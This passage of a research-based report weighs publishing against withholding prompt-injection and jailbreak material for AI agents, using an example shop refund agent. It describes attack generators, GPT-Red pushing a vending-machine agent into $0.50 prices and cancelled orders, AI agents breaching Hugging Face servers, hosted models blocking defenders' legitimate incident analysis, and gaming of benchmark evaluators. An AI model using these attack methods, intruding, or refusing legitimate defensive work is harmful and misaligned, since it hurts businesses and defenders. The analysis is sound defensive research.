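PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, but its attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The exception was Qwen3-4B with supervised fine-tuning, where PISmith's attacks gave a slightly better result.

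The sample is small, at 40 tasks. Apart from the gap between 19 and 11, PISmith and RL-Hammer differ by only one or two tasks in each row. If the 19 and the 11 came from independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 41 percentage points, which just includes zero. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the team picked them because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an undefended Qwen3-4B. The results are a stress test and do not estimate how often an agent would fail in ordinary use.

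He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to repetition. Once a generator finds a strategy that works, such as persuading the agent that the user's task is already complete, it can keep earning rewards by reusing that strategy on other tasks. Both generators have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could satisfy the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words. An agent trained on thousands of such variants may learn to resist one strategy but remain vulnerable to others. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that automated red-teamers often repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work.

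To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They reduced the descriptions to a smaller set of strategies, and a second language model graded from 0 to 1 how fully those strategies explained attacks from outside the collection. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off near 0.20, while PISmith's stopped improving early in the run.

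PIPETTE uses the same score to reward variety. Besides the usual reward for a successful attack, it earns

coverage reward = success × (1 − explained),

where success is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, and "explained" is how fully the strategies already found account for the attack. A successful attack that known strategies explain almost completely, with a score of 0.9, earns only 0.1. One with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8, and a failed attack earns nothing however original it is.

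On Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE's collection reached a coverage score of about 0.60. It also gave the best defence in all four rows of the table. It was the largest collection, with 8,299 attacks, so a large number of attacks does no harm if they use different strategies. But the three collections differed in size and in how the generators sampled attacks, and nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement. He et al. do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the gap.

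Adversarial training can also make an agent less useful. After supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Llama agent completed 15% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. It completed 41% when trained instead with PIPETTE's own method, which gives the agent feedback on individual words as well as on the final result.

Controls outside the model can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. He and colleagues tested CaMeL, in which one model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone and another, with no tools, reads the untrusted text. On Qwen3-4B, CaMeL cut the average success rate of fixed attacks from 33% to 2%. Under those attacks, the agent completed 37% of its users' tasks, down from 44% without CaMeL.

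The number of payloads in a published corpus is a poor measure of its value to defenders. Help Net Security suggests asking a vendor how many distinct techniques its tests covered, how well the agent resisted an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often the agent still did its job. A public description of 20 distinct techniques could be more useful to the shop's developer than thousands of working payloads based on three techniques.

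### OpenAI's private generator

OpenAI has combined a generator and oracles on a much larger scale. It trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against other models that were learning to defend themselves. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for causing a valid failure, and the defenders for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Each training scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as the body of an email or part of a web page, and what counted as a successful attack. OpenAI needed those success criteria to reward either side.

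OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier, which The Hacker News identifies as GPT-5.5. If the same ratio held in practice, an attacker would need roughly six times as many attempts for the same chance of success. OpenAI says the training did not affect the model's general capabilities or make it refuse legitimate requests more often.

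The sixfold fall is OpenAI's own figure, and it does not isolate GPT-Red's contribution. The two models probably differ in other ways, and OpenAI gives no result for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red. OpenAI had also used earlier automated attackers in training every production model since GPT-5.3, so the comparison is with a model trained against a weaker predecessor of GPT-Red. This suggests that a better generator helps but does not show by how much. OpenAI also says it kept finding new threats as it expanded the training, so there is no sign yet that the weaknesses are running out.

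One experiment shows why a company might keep such a generator to itself. GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation in which it could see the agent's tool calls, then used what it had learned on the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and says new safeguards are being tested. The shop's agent has similar powers, and anyone with a copy of GPT-Red could practise on a simulation of it.

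OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that attackers can't use its abilities. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an earlier version of this approach, in which an automated attacker looked for weaknesses in the company's browser agent so that OpenAI could patch them before anyone exploited them. Both cases support testing with a generator and an oracle, but they don't support publishing them, since OpenAI protected its users while keeping them private.

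### What open release adds

An incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, shows how restrictions can hinder defenders. In July 2026 a system of AI agents broke into some of the company's servers and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company first tried to analyse the log with leading models through commercial services. The log contained real attack commands and payloads, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to SC Media, the blocked requests went to Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and the intruders were OpenAI's agents.

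Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen passwords or attack data left Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the switch to a Chinese model attracted more attention than the intrusion. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

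The investigators benefited from an open model but did not need a public list of attacks, because they had a log left by the intruders. The case shows that a safeguard that judges a request by its text will sometimes block defenders, because they handle the same material as attackers. A restricted attack corpus could cause a similar delay if an investigator had to wait several days for approval.

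The table compares what defenders used in each case with who could get it.

| Case | What the defenders used | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Fuzzers and sanitizers | Anyone |
| PIPETTE | Two earlier attack generators, test tasks and open-weight models | Anyone, from published work |
| GPT-Red | A generator and scenarios with success criteria | OpenAI |
| AgentBreaker | A small open model, fine-tuned on attacks against mock agents | Anyone for the original model; NVIDIA made the training data |
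| Hugging Face | GLM-5.2 | Anyone with suitable hardware |

OSS-Fuzz and PIPETTE provide the best evidence for open release. He et al., who work at three universities, could compare attack generators because other researchers had already published the generators and the tasks. Public work even helped OpenAI, which tested GPT-Red on an internal copy of an arena that Dziemian et al. had built for human red-teamers. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. OpenAI could make that comparison because Dziemian et al. had shared their scenarios and the human results.

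In both cases, the people who benefited directly were researchers, who know how to use an attack generator to improve a model. A small shop owner would benefit later, if a developer released a hardened model or someone adapted the published oracles for shops. GPT-Red's protection comes only with OpenAI's models. A shop that builds its agent on Qwen does not get that protection and cannot run GPT-Red to test its agent.

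None of the five cases compares similar defenders with and without public material. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving one group of agent owners a set of techniques and an oracle template, giving a second group nothing, and having the same outside team attack both groups' agents a few months later. They would also need to record how many owners in the first group used the material, because an owner who downloads an oracle has to adapt it, run it and fix whatever it finds. OSS-Fuzz, by contrast, runs the tests for its projects and sends them the results.

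## How much does publication help attackers?

The case for releasing techniques and oracles assumes that attackers already know the techniques. This is plainly true for the shop's rule R1 (no refund above $100 without a manager's approval), because anyone can think of claiming that a manager has agreed. But a dishonest customer still needs a message that works on the shop's agent, and another if the shop blocks the first.

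A publication can help attackers by giving them a technique, a working payload, or a generator that produces payloads at scale. Even if the technique is already public, attackers may not have working payloads or a generator.

### When publication favours attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when published research helps people misuse a technology more than it helps others defend against it. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld because it could mass-produce fake text. Critics of that decision borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after warning the maker. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that those arguments depend on features of software that other fields may lack.

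They name two main factors on the attackers' side. The first is counterfactual possession, meaning that attackers would get the knowledge even without publication, by discovering it or learning it from one another. The second is attackers' ability to understand and apply the knowledge. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

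Both factors apply to defenders too. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to get it to everyone who needs it.

Software flaws do well on these tests because a developer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users may receive it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Owners had no simple way to fix the problem completely, short of replacing the lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, mainly because misuse of AI often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

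Attacks on agents fall between these cases. The shop can change its agent for every customer at once, and it can fix R1 completely by building the approval check into the refund tool. If a rule depends on the model's judgement, training only makes violations rarer, so attackers can use published material for longer.

The table applies the framework to each part of the shop's test.

| Part | Could attackers get it anyway? | What they need to use it | What defenders gain |
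|---|---|---|---|
| Attack technique | Usually | The skill to write a working payload | A weakness to test for |
| Seeds | Yes, if they are ordinary requests | A way to turn them into attacks | Realistic starting points |
| Payloads | Some, from existing collections | An agent with the same weakness | A quick check of their own agent |
| Operators and generator | Yes, if they can build one | A target to test against | New tests after each change |
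| Sandbox | Only by guessing the tools and rules | Some technical skill | A safe place to test |
| Traces | Rarely, for tool calls they can't see | The skill to interpret them | Examples of how rules fail |
| Oracle | In part, because they can see some results | Access to traces, or a copy of the agent | Verdicts on their own tests |
| Scorecard | Yes, by attacking each rule | Payloads for the weak rules | A list of controls to strengthen |

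### One operator and 674 attacks

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, May 2026), a paper from the security company Dreadnode, shows how much a tool can add to public techniques. It describes an AI agent that red-teams for its operator. The operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of transforming a prompt, runs the attacks and scores the results.

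In their case study, one person made 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours without writing any code. The reported success rate was 85%. Llama Scout is a mid-size open model from April 2025, so the result doesn't show how well the tool would work against a current leading model. The attacks were also meant to produce harmful text, not unauthorised tool calls.

The 85% success rate is generous. It matches the 573 attacks that the tool recorded as "findings", but the tool classified only 401 attacks as full jailbreaks and 20 as partial ones, so at least 152 of the findings must have been refusals. Counting only full jailbreaks, the rate is 59.5%. By the paper's measure, attacks with no added transformation succeeded 80% of the time, so the many transformations may have contributed less than the search methods and the model's weakness.

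Dheekonda said in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that the underlying techniques were already public, and that only access and scale change. He considers misuse a smaller risk than organisations failing to test their systems before attackers do. He also said that he "had not coordinated disclosure with Meta prior to publication", although the paper prints harmful output from Llama Scout word for word. He had not checked whether later versions of the model resist the same attacks.

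His reply supports the premise about techniques, but he concedes that the tool lets people combine and run attacks with less effort, where they previously needed scripting skill. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the tool extends the Goldilocks zone to less capable attackers.

Nobody has measured how much the tool helps attackers. The paper doesn't compare its operator with someone using earlier public tools, such as Microsoft's PyRIT or NVIDIA's Garak. Nobody has formally compared the agent with human experts either, though Dheekonda thinks experts are still better at long or unfamiliar attacks. Some models with strong safety training refused to plan attacks for the tool, so his team used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which an attacker could also do.

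Shevlane and Dafoe also object to a common version of the "already public" argument, in which researchers say that their own paper adds little to the existing literature or that someone else would soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to set such considerations aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every team publishes because its own contribution seems small, the field may still give attackers a great deal. But this objection is weaker for an old trick such as claiming a manager's approval, because researchers couldn't keep it from attackers even if they all agreed to stay silent.

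### Turning papers into programs

A research team may withhold code it considers too dangerous to release but still publish a paper explaining the technique. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., first released February 2026) tested how easily language models could rebuild the withheld code from the paper. One agent reads a paper and writes a plan, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan and returns it for correction. Models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI filled these roles, so those companies' safeguards did not prevent the work.

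The system reproduced 30 jailbreak attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. Their success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher, and differed from the published rates by an average of 5.7 points in either direction.

For eight of the attacks, the system had no usable public code and worked from the paper alone. Its versions succeeded 85.6% of the time on average, compared with 90.0% in the original papers, so the lack of code did little to reduce the attacks' effectiveness.

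A second test gives more support for withholding code. Fang and colleagues took five attacks that did have public code and rebuilt each one with and without that code.

| Version | Average success rate on the five attacks |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt from the paper alone | 66.5% |
| Reported in the original papers | 77.0% |
| Rebuilt from the paper and the code | 86.3% |

The code added about 5 points for the simplest attacks and 49 for an attack with an elaborate set-up, which gained the most. The average gain of about 20 points may be higher than usual, because Fang and colleagues chose the five attacks partly from those whose rebuilt versions had most exceeded the published results. But the pattern suggests that withholding code is more useful for a complicated generator than for a technique that is essentially a prompt template. None of the 30 attacks tested an agent's tool calls, so applying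 this to agents is an inference.

Withholding code can also delay defenders. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that 36% of a sample of peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology were effectively closed-source. It warns that attackers may benefit while defenders rebuild an attack to test for it. If rebuilding takes half an hour, withholding the code delays both attackers and defenders less.

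An attacker with working code may still lack a payload that succeeds on a particular target. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 29.5% on GPT-5.1, both now old, and 9.1% on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Half the attacks never worked on GPT-OSS-120B. One attack succeeded every time on one model and never on another.

Fang and colleagues released their code. They acknowledge that it may make misuse easier and call for responsible deployment, but they argue that defenders need tests that keep up with new attacks.

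### Publishing a generator's findings without the generator

*Should We Publish AI Attacks We Discover?*, from the research project Failure-First, explains why the project treats its attack generator differently from the attacks it finds. Failure-First has catalogued 82 jailbreak techniques and tested them on 190 models. Its generator used seven mutation operators to produce 39 attacks over four generations. The generator didn't rediscover the attack families that the project's researchers had found, but it did combine two known approaches into a new type of attack.

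The project published these results but withheld the generator's code, seeds and scoring functions. It argues that defenders can use a general finding to decide what to test, but that the generator would let anyone produce many attacks. Before publishing, it considers how new and specific the material is, whether someone could use it to automate attacks, whether its defensive value justifies the risk, and whether defenders can act on it.

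Failure-First accepts that an attacker could build a similar generator, which weakens the case for withholding its own. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that a published description may be enough to build a simple one. Withholding would then mainly stop people who can run a program but can't build one, even with an AI coding agent. These include small companies that want to test their own agents. Failure-First calls its decision a judgement call and says reasonable people disagree about where to draw the line.

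### How an attacker can use an oracle

The scoring functions that Failure-First withheld are a kind of oracle. Defenders can use their verdicts to find the runs that broke a rule, but attackers can use the same verdicts to choose which inputs their generator should build on.

Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with detection systems. The developers of Grover, a model that generates fake news articles, also built a detector for them. When they discarded the articles the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make a detector freely available.

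Feedback from the target seems to help attackers on average. In Fang and colleagues' tests, attacks that used the target's replies to revise their prompts succeeded 60.3% of the time, while attacks that adapted their prompts without consulting the target succeeded 49.4% of the time. The two groups differed in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. Against GPT-5.1, the attacks that used the target's replies succeeded only 26.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for methods that tried many candidates and kept the best.

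An oracle that gives partial credit can help an attacker much more than one that reports only success or failure. Suppose a payload needs three features to work, and each new variant has a 1 in 20 chance of containing each of them. If the oracle reports only success or failure, a generator that starts afresh each time needs 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 attempts on average. If the score shows when the generator has found a feature, it can keep that feature and look for the next, which takes about 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 attempts in total. Real attacks rarely divide so neatly into separate features.

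An attacker who uses an oracle this way needs access to the target or a good copy of it. The R1 oracle needs the shop's traces, which a customer can't see. A customer can already see whether the $140 has arrived, so a simple verdict adds almost nothing. An oracle would be more useful to someone who plants instructions in a product review and never sees how the agent responds, but only if that person can run a copy of the agent.

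Publishing the sandbox with the oracle makes it easier to build a copy of the target agent. An attacker could practise on the copy, as GPT-Red did before attacking OpenAI's vending-machine agent. An outsider's copy might still use the wrong model or instructions, so payloads that worked on it could fail on the real agent. Cost is a weaker obstacle, since AgentBreaker's developers put an average scan at less than a dollar.

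A published oracle can also help an attacker avoid detection. If the shop uses its R1 oracle to monitor the live agent, anyone who reads the code can look for gaps in it, such as a failure to add up several small refunds for the same order. Before publication, the shop can close the gaps it knows about, but it may miss some.

### What happened after people published software exploits

Records of what attackers do after publication go back further for software. Some show that publication can have a large effect even when a few attackers already know what is being published. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes research by Bilge and Dumitras on 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. The attacks had lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and their volume then rose by as much as 100,000 times.

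Security researchers have long disagreed about whether to release exploit code, which demonstrates or carries out an attack on a flaw. CPS-VO's *Publishing Exploits Early Doesn't Encourage Patching or Help Defense, Data Shows* summarises the dispute. Supporters say early release helps authorised testers, encourages patching and convinces people that a flaw is real. Opponents say it gives attackers code they could not have written. According to Computer Weekly, ethical hackers released their code before a patch was available in about a third of cases.

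Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021) tested some of these claims using data from nearly 500 organisations. When exploit code appeared before the patch, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch came first. Organisations took slightly longer to fix the flaws (63 days compared with 53), and security companies tended to take longer to release the signatures that detect attacks.

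The report covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of them, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. Attackers therefore exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code and 2.6% of those without. Among exploited flaws, those with public code accounted for nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without. An earlier volume, the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, found that detected attacks increased fivefold when exploit code came out.

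These figures don't prove that publication caused the attacks, because researchers may write code for the same flaws that attackers prefer, such as those in widely used software. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute say they ruled out the alternatives, but they tested only whether early code led to faster fixes or earlier detection. Kenna commissioned the research and sells services that help companies decide which flaws to fix first.

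The same figures show that attackers often ignore published code and often attack without it. About 80% of the flaws with public code had no recorded attacks. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports that about two-thirds of the exploitations organisations observed had no known public code, though many kinds of attack don't require any.

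Allodi, Massacci and Williams offer a possible explanation. In their model, attackers who target large numbers of people keep using existing toolkits while enough users remain vulnerable to them. New code may therefore matter most once someone adds it to a tool. Wade Baker of the Cyentia Institute told Help Net Security that including the code in hacking tools, whether legitimate or malicious, makes it faster and cheaper to find and exploit weaknesses.

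More recent evidence suggests that disclosing flaws need not increase attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied large US companies that had early access from Anthropic to a model that finds software flaws. These companies more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian companies without access. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points from a starting rate of 1.4%, while the number exploited did not change. The companies also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

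Mosk's results concern the disclosure of flaws, not the release of exploit code. The shop's closest equivalent to disclosing a flaw would be to publish how its agent broke R1 after the refund tool began to enforce the approval check. Publishing a corpus of payloads that still work on other shops' agents would be more like releasing exploit code for an unpatched flaw.

### Did attackers reuse published prompt injections?

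Prompt injection is already common on the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports about 15,400 confirmed injections on 11,700 pages. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses, plus results from two services that scan the internet. The table groups the injections by apparent purpose, and some injections appear in more than one row.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
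|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Many of the injections are defensive, and 78% came from the websites' own operators. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models process the pages, the models followed the injected instructions in at most 8% of trials. The rates were highest when smaller models received the page as plain text. When the models received the page with its structure intact, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

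The texts are highly repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them. Nearly all are direct orders to the AI system to drop its current task, often in stock phrases. This repetition shows that people reuse the basic technique, but they may not have copied it from researchers. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases taken or adapted from published attacks and reports, so their method favoured texts that resemble published ones. The basic wording is also too widespread to trace to any one publication.

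In April 2026, Google reported more direct evidence from a search of several monthly archives of the public web, each containing two to three billion pages. It found a few attempts to steal data but no significant number of advanced attacks, such as those using the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Google concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale.

Google's search would have missed attacks that were unusually worded or posted on most social media sites. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. Attackers may therefore start using published payloads later, if the targeted agents are still vulnerable.

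Some attackers already go beyond stock phrases. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified 22 techniques that attackers had used to build payloads, including some not previously seen in injections on web pages. One scam advertisement contained hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real advertisement checker. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these attacks, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them.

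Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes similar work by the security company Forcepoint, whose system also flagged familiar phrases on public websites. None of these searches would detect an attempt to break R1, which would take place in the shop's private chat. The shop could compare its chat logs with published corpora, but a close match might be a coincidence if the wording is simple.

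None of these studies measures how much a publication helps someone attack an agent. To find out, researchers could recruit four groups of people with similar skill. One group would get a description of a technique, another a corpus and a third a generator, while the fourth would use only what it could already find online. Each group would attack the same agent for the same length of time, and an oracle would count the rules the agent broke. Researchers would also need to repeat the test after the agent's developer had time to respond to the same material, since the developer might use it to prevent some of the attacks.

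## What do researchers publish, and what do they hold back?

Until someone runs such an experiment, researchers have to decide what to release without knowing how much it would help an attacker. Some teams publish every prompt that worked. Others publish the program that generated the prompts but withhold the prompts, and still others publish the prompts but withhold the replies.

### JailbreakBench and the open toolkits

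In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) complain that many jailbreak studies are impossible to reproduce because researchers withhold their prompts or code, or test commercial models that keep changing. Their own benchmark is almost entirely public. It contains 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. For each attack, a public repository holds the prompts, the model's replies, the judge's verdicts and the number of queries the attack needed. Anyone adding an attack to the leaderboard has to submit the prompts too.

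Before publishing, Chao and colleagues shared their jailbreak prompts and results with leading AI companies. They argue that publication adds little danger because the code for most jailbreak attacks was already public, and because search engines can find most of the harmful information that the prompts extract. They also expect developers to train models on the prompts to make them more resistant to jailbreaks.

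The point about search engines doesn't apply to agents, which can do things a search engine can't, such as issue a $140 refund. The point about training still holds, though He and colleagues' results suggest that the prompts need to be varied.

Other researchers, including the team behind Google's Gemini 1.5, began using the material within two months of the first version. One of the benchmark's first four attacks was the most popular template from a public jailbreak website. It worked on 90% of the harmful requests with Vicuna, an open model, but on none with Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked the template because it was so popular. These models are all old now, but a published payload could be blocked in the same way. A company that hosts its own model can block the text for every user, while people who have downloaded an open model may keep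 running a vulnerable copy.

Software for running attacks is also public. Promptfoo, Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's Garak are open-source programs that send attacks to a model and score its replies. Their users decide whether to publish what they find. Owiredu-Ashley extended PyRIT's code for managing conversations to build ADVERSA, the system that tested how far model judges agree.

### Withholding the prompts but releasing the attacker

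Owiredu-Ashley released most of the ADVERSA work but withheld the prompts that produced jailbreaks, arguing that their exact wording could help attackers more than it would help research. Researchers who want to repeat the work can ask for the prompts. The public release includes the code, the judges' reasoning and the attacking model, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned to write attacks.

The attacking model is probably more useful to an attacker than the prompts. In early tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, and the fine-tuned model removes most of that obstacle. Three of the four jailbreaks in the experiment came from the fine-tuned model's first message. Someone with the hardware to run this model could produce new, similar prompts without having the originals.

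Owiredu-Ashley did not notify the models' developers, because the attacks used well-known approaches such as presenting a harmful request as academic research. The attacking model's training data included harmful requests from JailbreakBench and two other public benchmarks. Public test material can therefore help train models to attack as well as to defend, although this attacking model was a research tool.

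*AgentKillChain* (O'Connor, 2026), a benchmark of agents with memory and tools, follows almost the opposite policy. O'Connor publishes the attack prompts, the code and the results for each model, but withholds the full conversations because they can contain private system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), diagnostic messages from the companies hosting the models, and unsafe output.

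O'Connor publishes each conversation's length and SHA-256 digest instead of the conversation itself. The digest is a short fingerprint calculated from the text. An auditor who later receives the conversation can recalculate the digest to confirm that nobody has changed it, but this doesn't show that the run was genuine.

The benchmark tested 45 models on 40 scenarios, and simple rules flagged 25 of the 1,800 runs, or 1.39%. Sixteen of the 25 came from one family of attacks, which presents a dangerous tool call as a routine check. The prompts are public, and they are so simple that they give attackers very little help. Publishing them also lets readers see how narrow the test is. Most families use the same short text in all five of their scenarios, so the low rate is weak evidence about attacks tailored to a particular agent.

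### The decisions compared

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, holds back much more. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the consortium's policy. The table compares this policy with the others, including the one for Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection competition.

| Released by | Techniques | Payloads | Generator code | Oracle | Results for each model |
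|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues (JailbreakBench) | Public | Public | Left to each attack's developers | Public | Public |
| Developers of PyRIT, Garak and Promptfoo | Public | Supplied or generated | Public | Public | Left to users |
| Owiredu-Ashley (ADVERSA) | Described in general terms | On request | Public, with the attacking model | Public | Public |
| O'Connor (AgentKillChain) | Public | Public | Public test code | Public | Public, without conversations |
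| Gray Swan (competition) | Described | 95 public, most withheld | None, since people wrote the attacks | Public | Public |
| Maple and colleagues (MLCommons) | Public taxonomy, but the chosen attacks are secret | Withheld | Withheld | Rubric, rules and error rates public; models, prompts and thresholds withheld | Overall results public, details withheld |

Everyone who tested models published an overall result for each model. Publication policies differ most on payloads, and only MLCommons withholds a substantial part of its oracle.

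### What the MLCommons benchmark measures

The benchmark tests whether jailbreaks make a model less safe. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, including violent crime, hate and privacy.

The researchers chose the requests from about 12,000 in a public set. They kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two of 12 systems, which showed that the request could cause harm. They then ranked these by how many systems responded safely, because an attack can only weaken a safeguard that exists. Two reviewers picked 24 requests from the top 75 in each category, preferring short and direct ones.

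Each model received every request in its original form and in versions rewritten by jailbreak attacks. Maple and colleagues used 12 attacks but left one out of the results because their automatic evaluator could not handle it properly.

The evaluator is a group of language models that gives each response two scores from 0 to 2. *Legitimization* measures how far the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and *enablement* measures how much it would help someone carry it out. In nine of the 11 categories, a response is rated unsafe if it scores 2 on either scale. In the other two, privacy and sexual content, only the enablement score counts.

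The main measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe-response rate without attacks − safe-response rate under attack.

Across all eight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them. The safe-response rate therefore fell by 7.57 percentage points, a drop called the Resilience Gap. A reader who saw only the 18.65% attack success rate would not know that the models often gave unsafe responses to the unmodified requests.

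The average combines very different results. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, while three of the five larger ones had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. A negative gap may mean the model recognised the jailbreak and refused. But the model may also have failed to understand the rewritten request, or the evaluator may have missed harmful content in an unusual format. Maple and colleagues cannot yet tell which explanation is right.

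The gap also varied by type of harm. The share of unsafe responses rose most for violent crime, from 1.56% to 16.67%, but fell for sexual content, from 20.31% to 17.67%. Some of these percentages represent very few responses. Each category has 192 responses without attacks (24 requests to each of eight models), so 1.56% is three responses.

Role-play and template attacks worked best, with 35.7% of responses unsafe. The rate was between 12.0% and 14.9% for attacks that disguised the text with encodings or unusual characters, directly ordered the model to ignore its rules, or made small changes to the wording.

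The benchmark covers single text messages and excludes longer conversations, images and agents that use tools, so its results can't be used to predict how often an agent would break a rule such as R1, the shop's limit on refunds. Its release policy is still a useful precedent, because a team that tests agents must make the same decisions about payloads, code, oracles and results.

### Why MLCommons withholds attacks and parts of its oracle

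Maple and colleagues have two reasons for secrecy. One is misuse, since publishing exact prompts and working code would make attacks easier. The other is gaming, where a developer raises a model's score without making it more resistant to attacks in general.

Preventing misuse is a weaker reason to withhold the MLCommons attacks than it would be for new ones, because they all came from published research, reports by practitioners and community submissions. Fang and colleagues showed that language models can rebuild many jailbreak attacks from the papers that describe them. But MLCommons also tried various settings for each attack on three models and kept those with the highest success rates. Publishing the collection would save attackers this work by showing them which known methods to use and how to set them up.

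Preventing gaming is a stronger reason for secrecy. A developer who had the prompts could train a model to refuse them, and the model's score would improve even if slightly different attacks still worked. A developer who knew the evaluator's models and instructions could train the model to write responses that the evaluator would wrongly accept. MLCommons therefore publishes the standard responses must meet but not the details of the evaluator that applies it.

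Chao and colleagues deal with the second problem differently. They publish their judge but don't allow anyone submitting an attack or defence to use it during development. They also reserve the right to check submissions by hand and flag those with many false positives. Publishing the judge lets others inspect it, but nobody can easily prove that a developer hasn't used it in private.

Maple and colleagues also cite BenchRisk, a study of how benchmarks fail, which found that most public benchmarks have "near-zero longevity". Several people worked on both BenchRisk and the MLCommons benchmark, so the finding is not independent support for the policy. It does fit Anthropic's experience with Agent Red Teaming, which became so easy that it no longer distinguished between the company's newer models.

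The two reasons for secrecy last for different lengths of time. Once MLCommons retires a set of prompts, it no longer has to worry about developers training on them. But people can still misuse the prompts for as long as vulnerable models are in use, and nobody can update every downloaded copy of an open model.

MLCommons's protection against gaming is also incomplete. Its 264 requests come from a public set, so developers can train on the originals, though not on the rewritten versions. Maple and colleagues plan to use a private set in future.

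### Restricting access or replacing the prompts

Benchmark developers can limit gaming without keeping every prompt secret by restricting access to the data or releasing it in numbered versions. According to Maple and colleagues, SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests for testing refusals, does both. Restricting access lets other researchers run the same test, but it limits gaming only if nobody passes the data on.

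The other way is to write new prompts for each edition. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, built a system called JBDistill that does this with little human work:

1. Start with a list of harmful requests, in this case 200 from an existing benchmark.
2. Run several published attacks on a few small open models to produce a large pool of prompts.
3. Count how many of the small models each prompt breaks.
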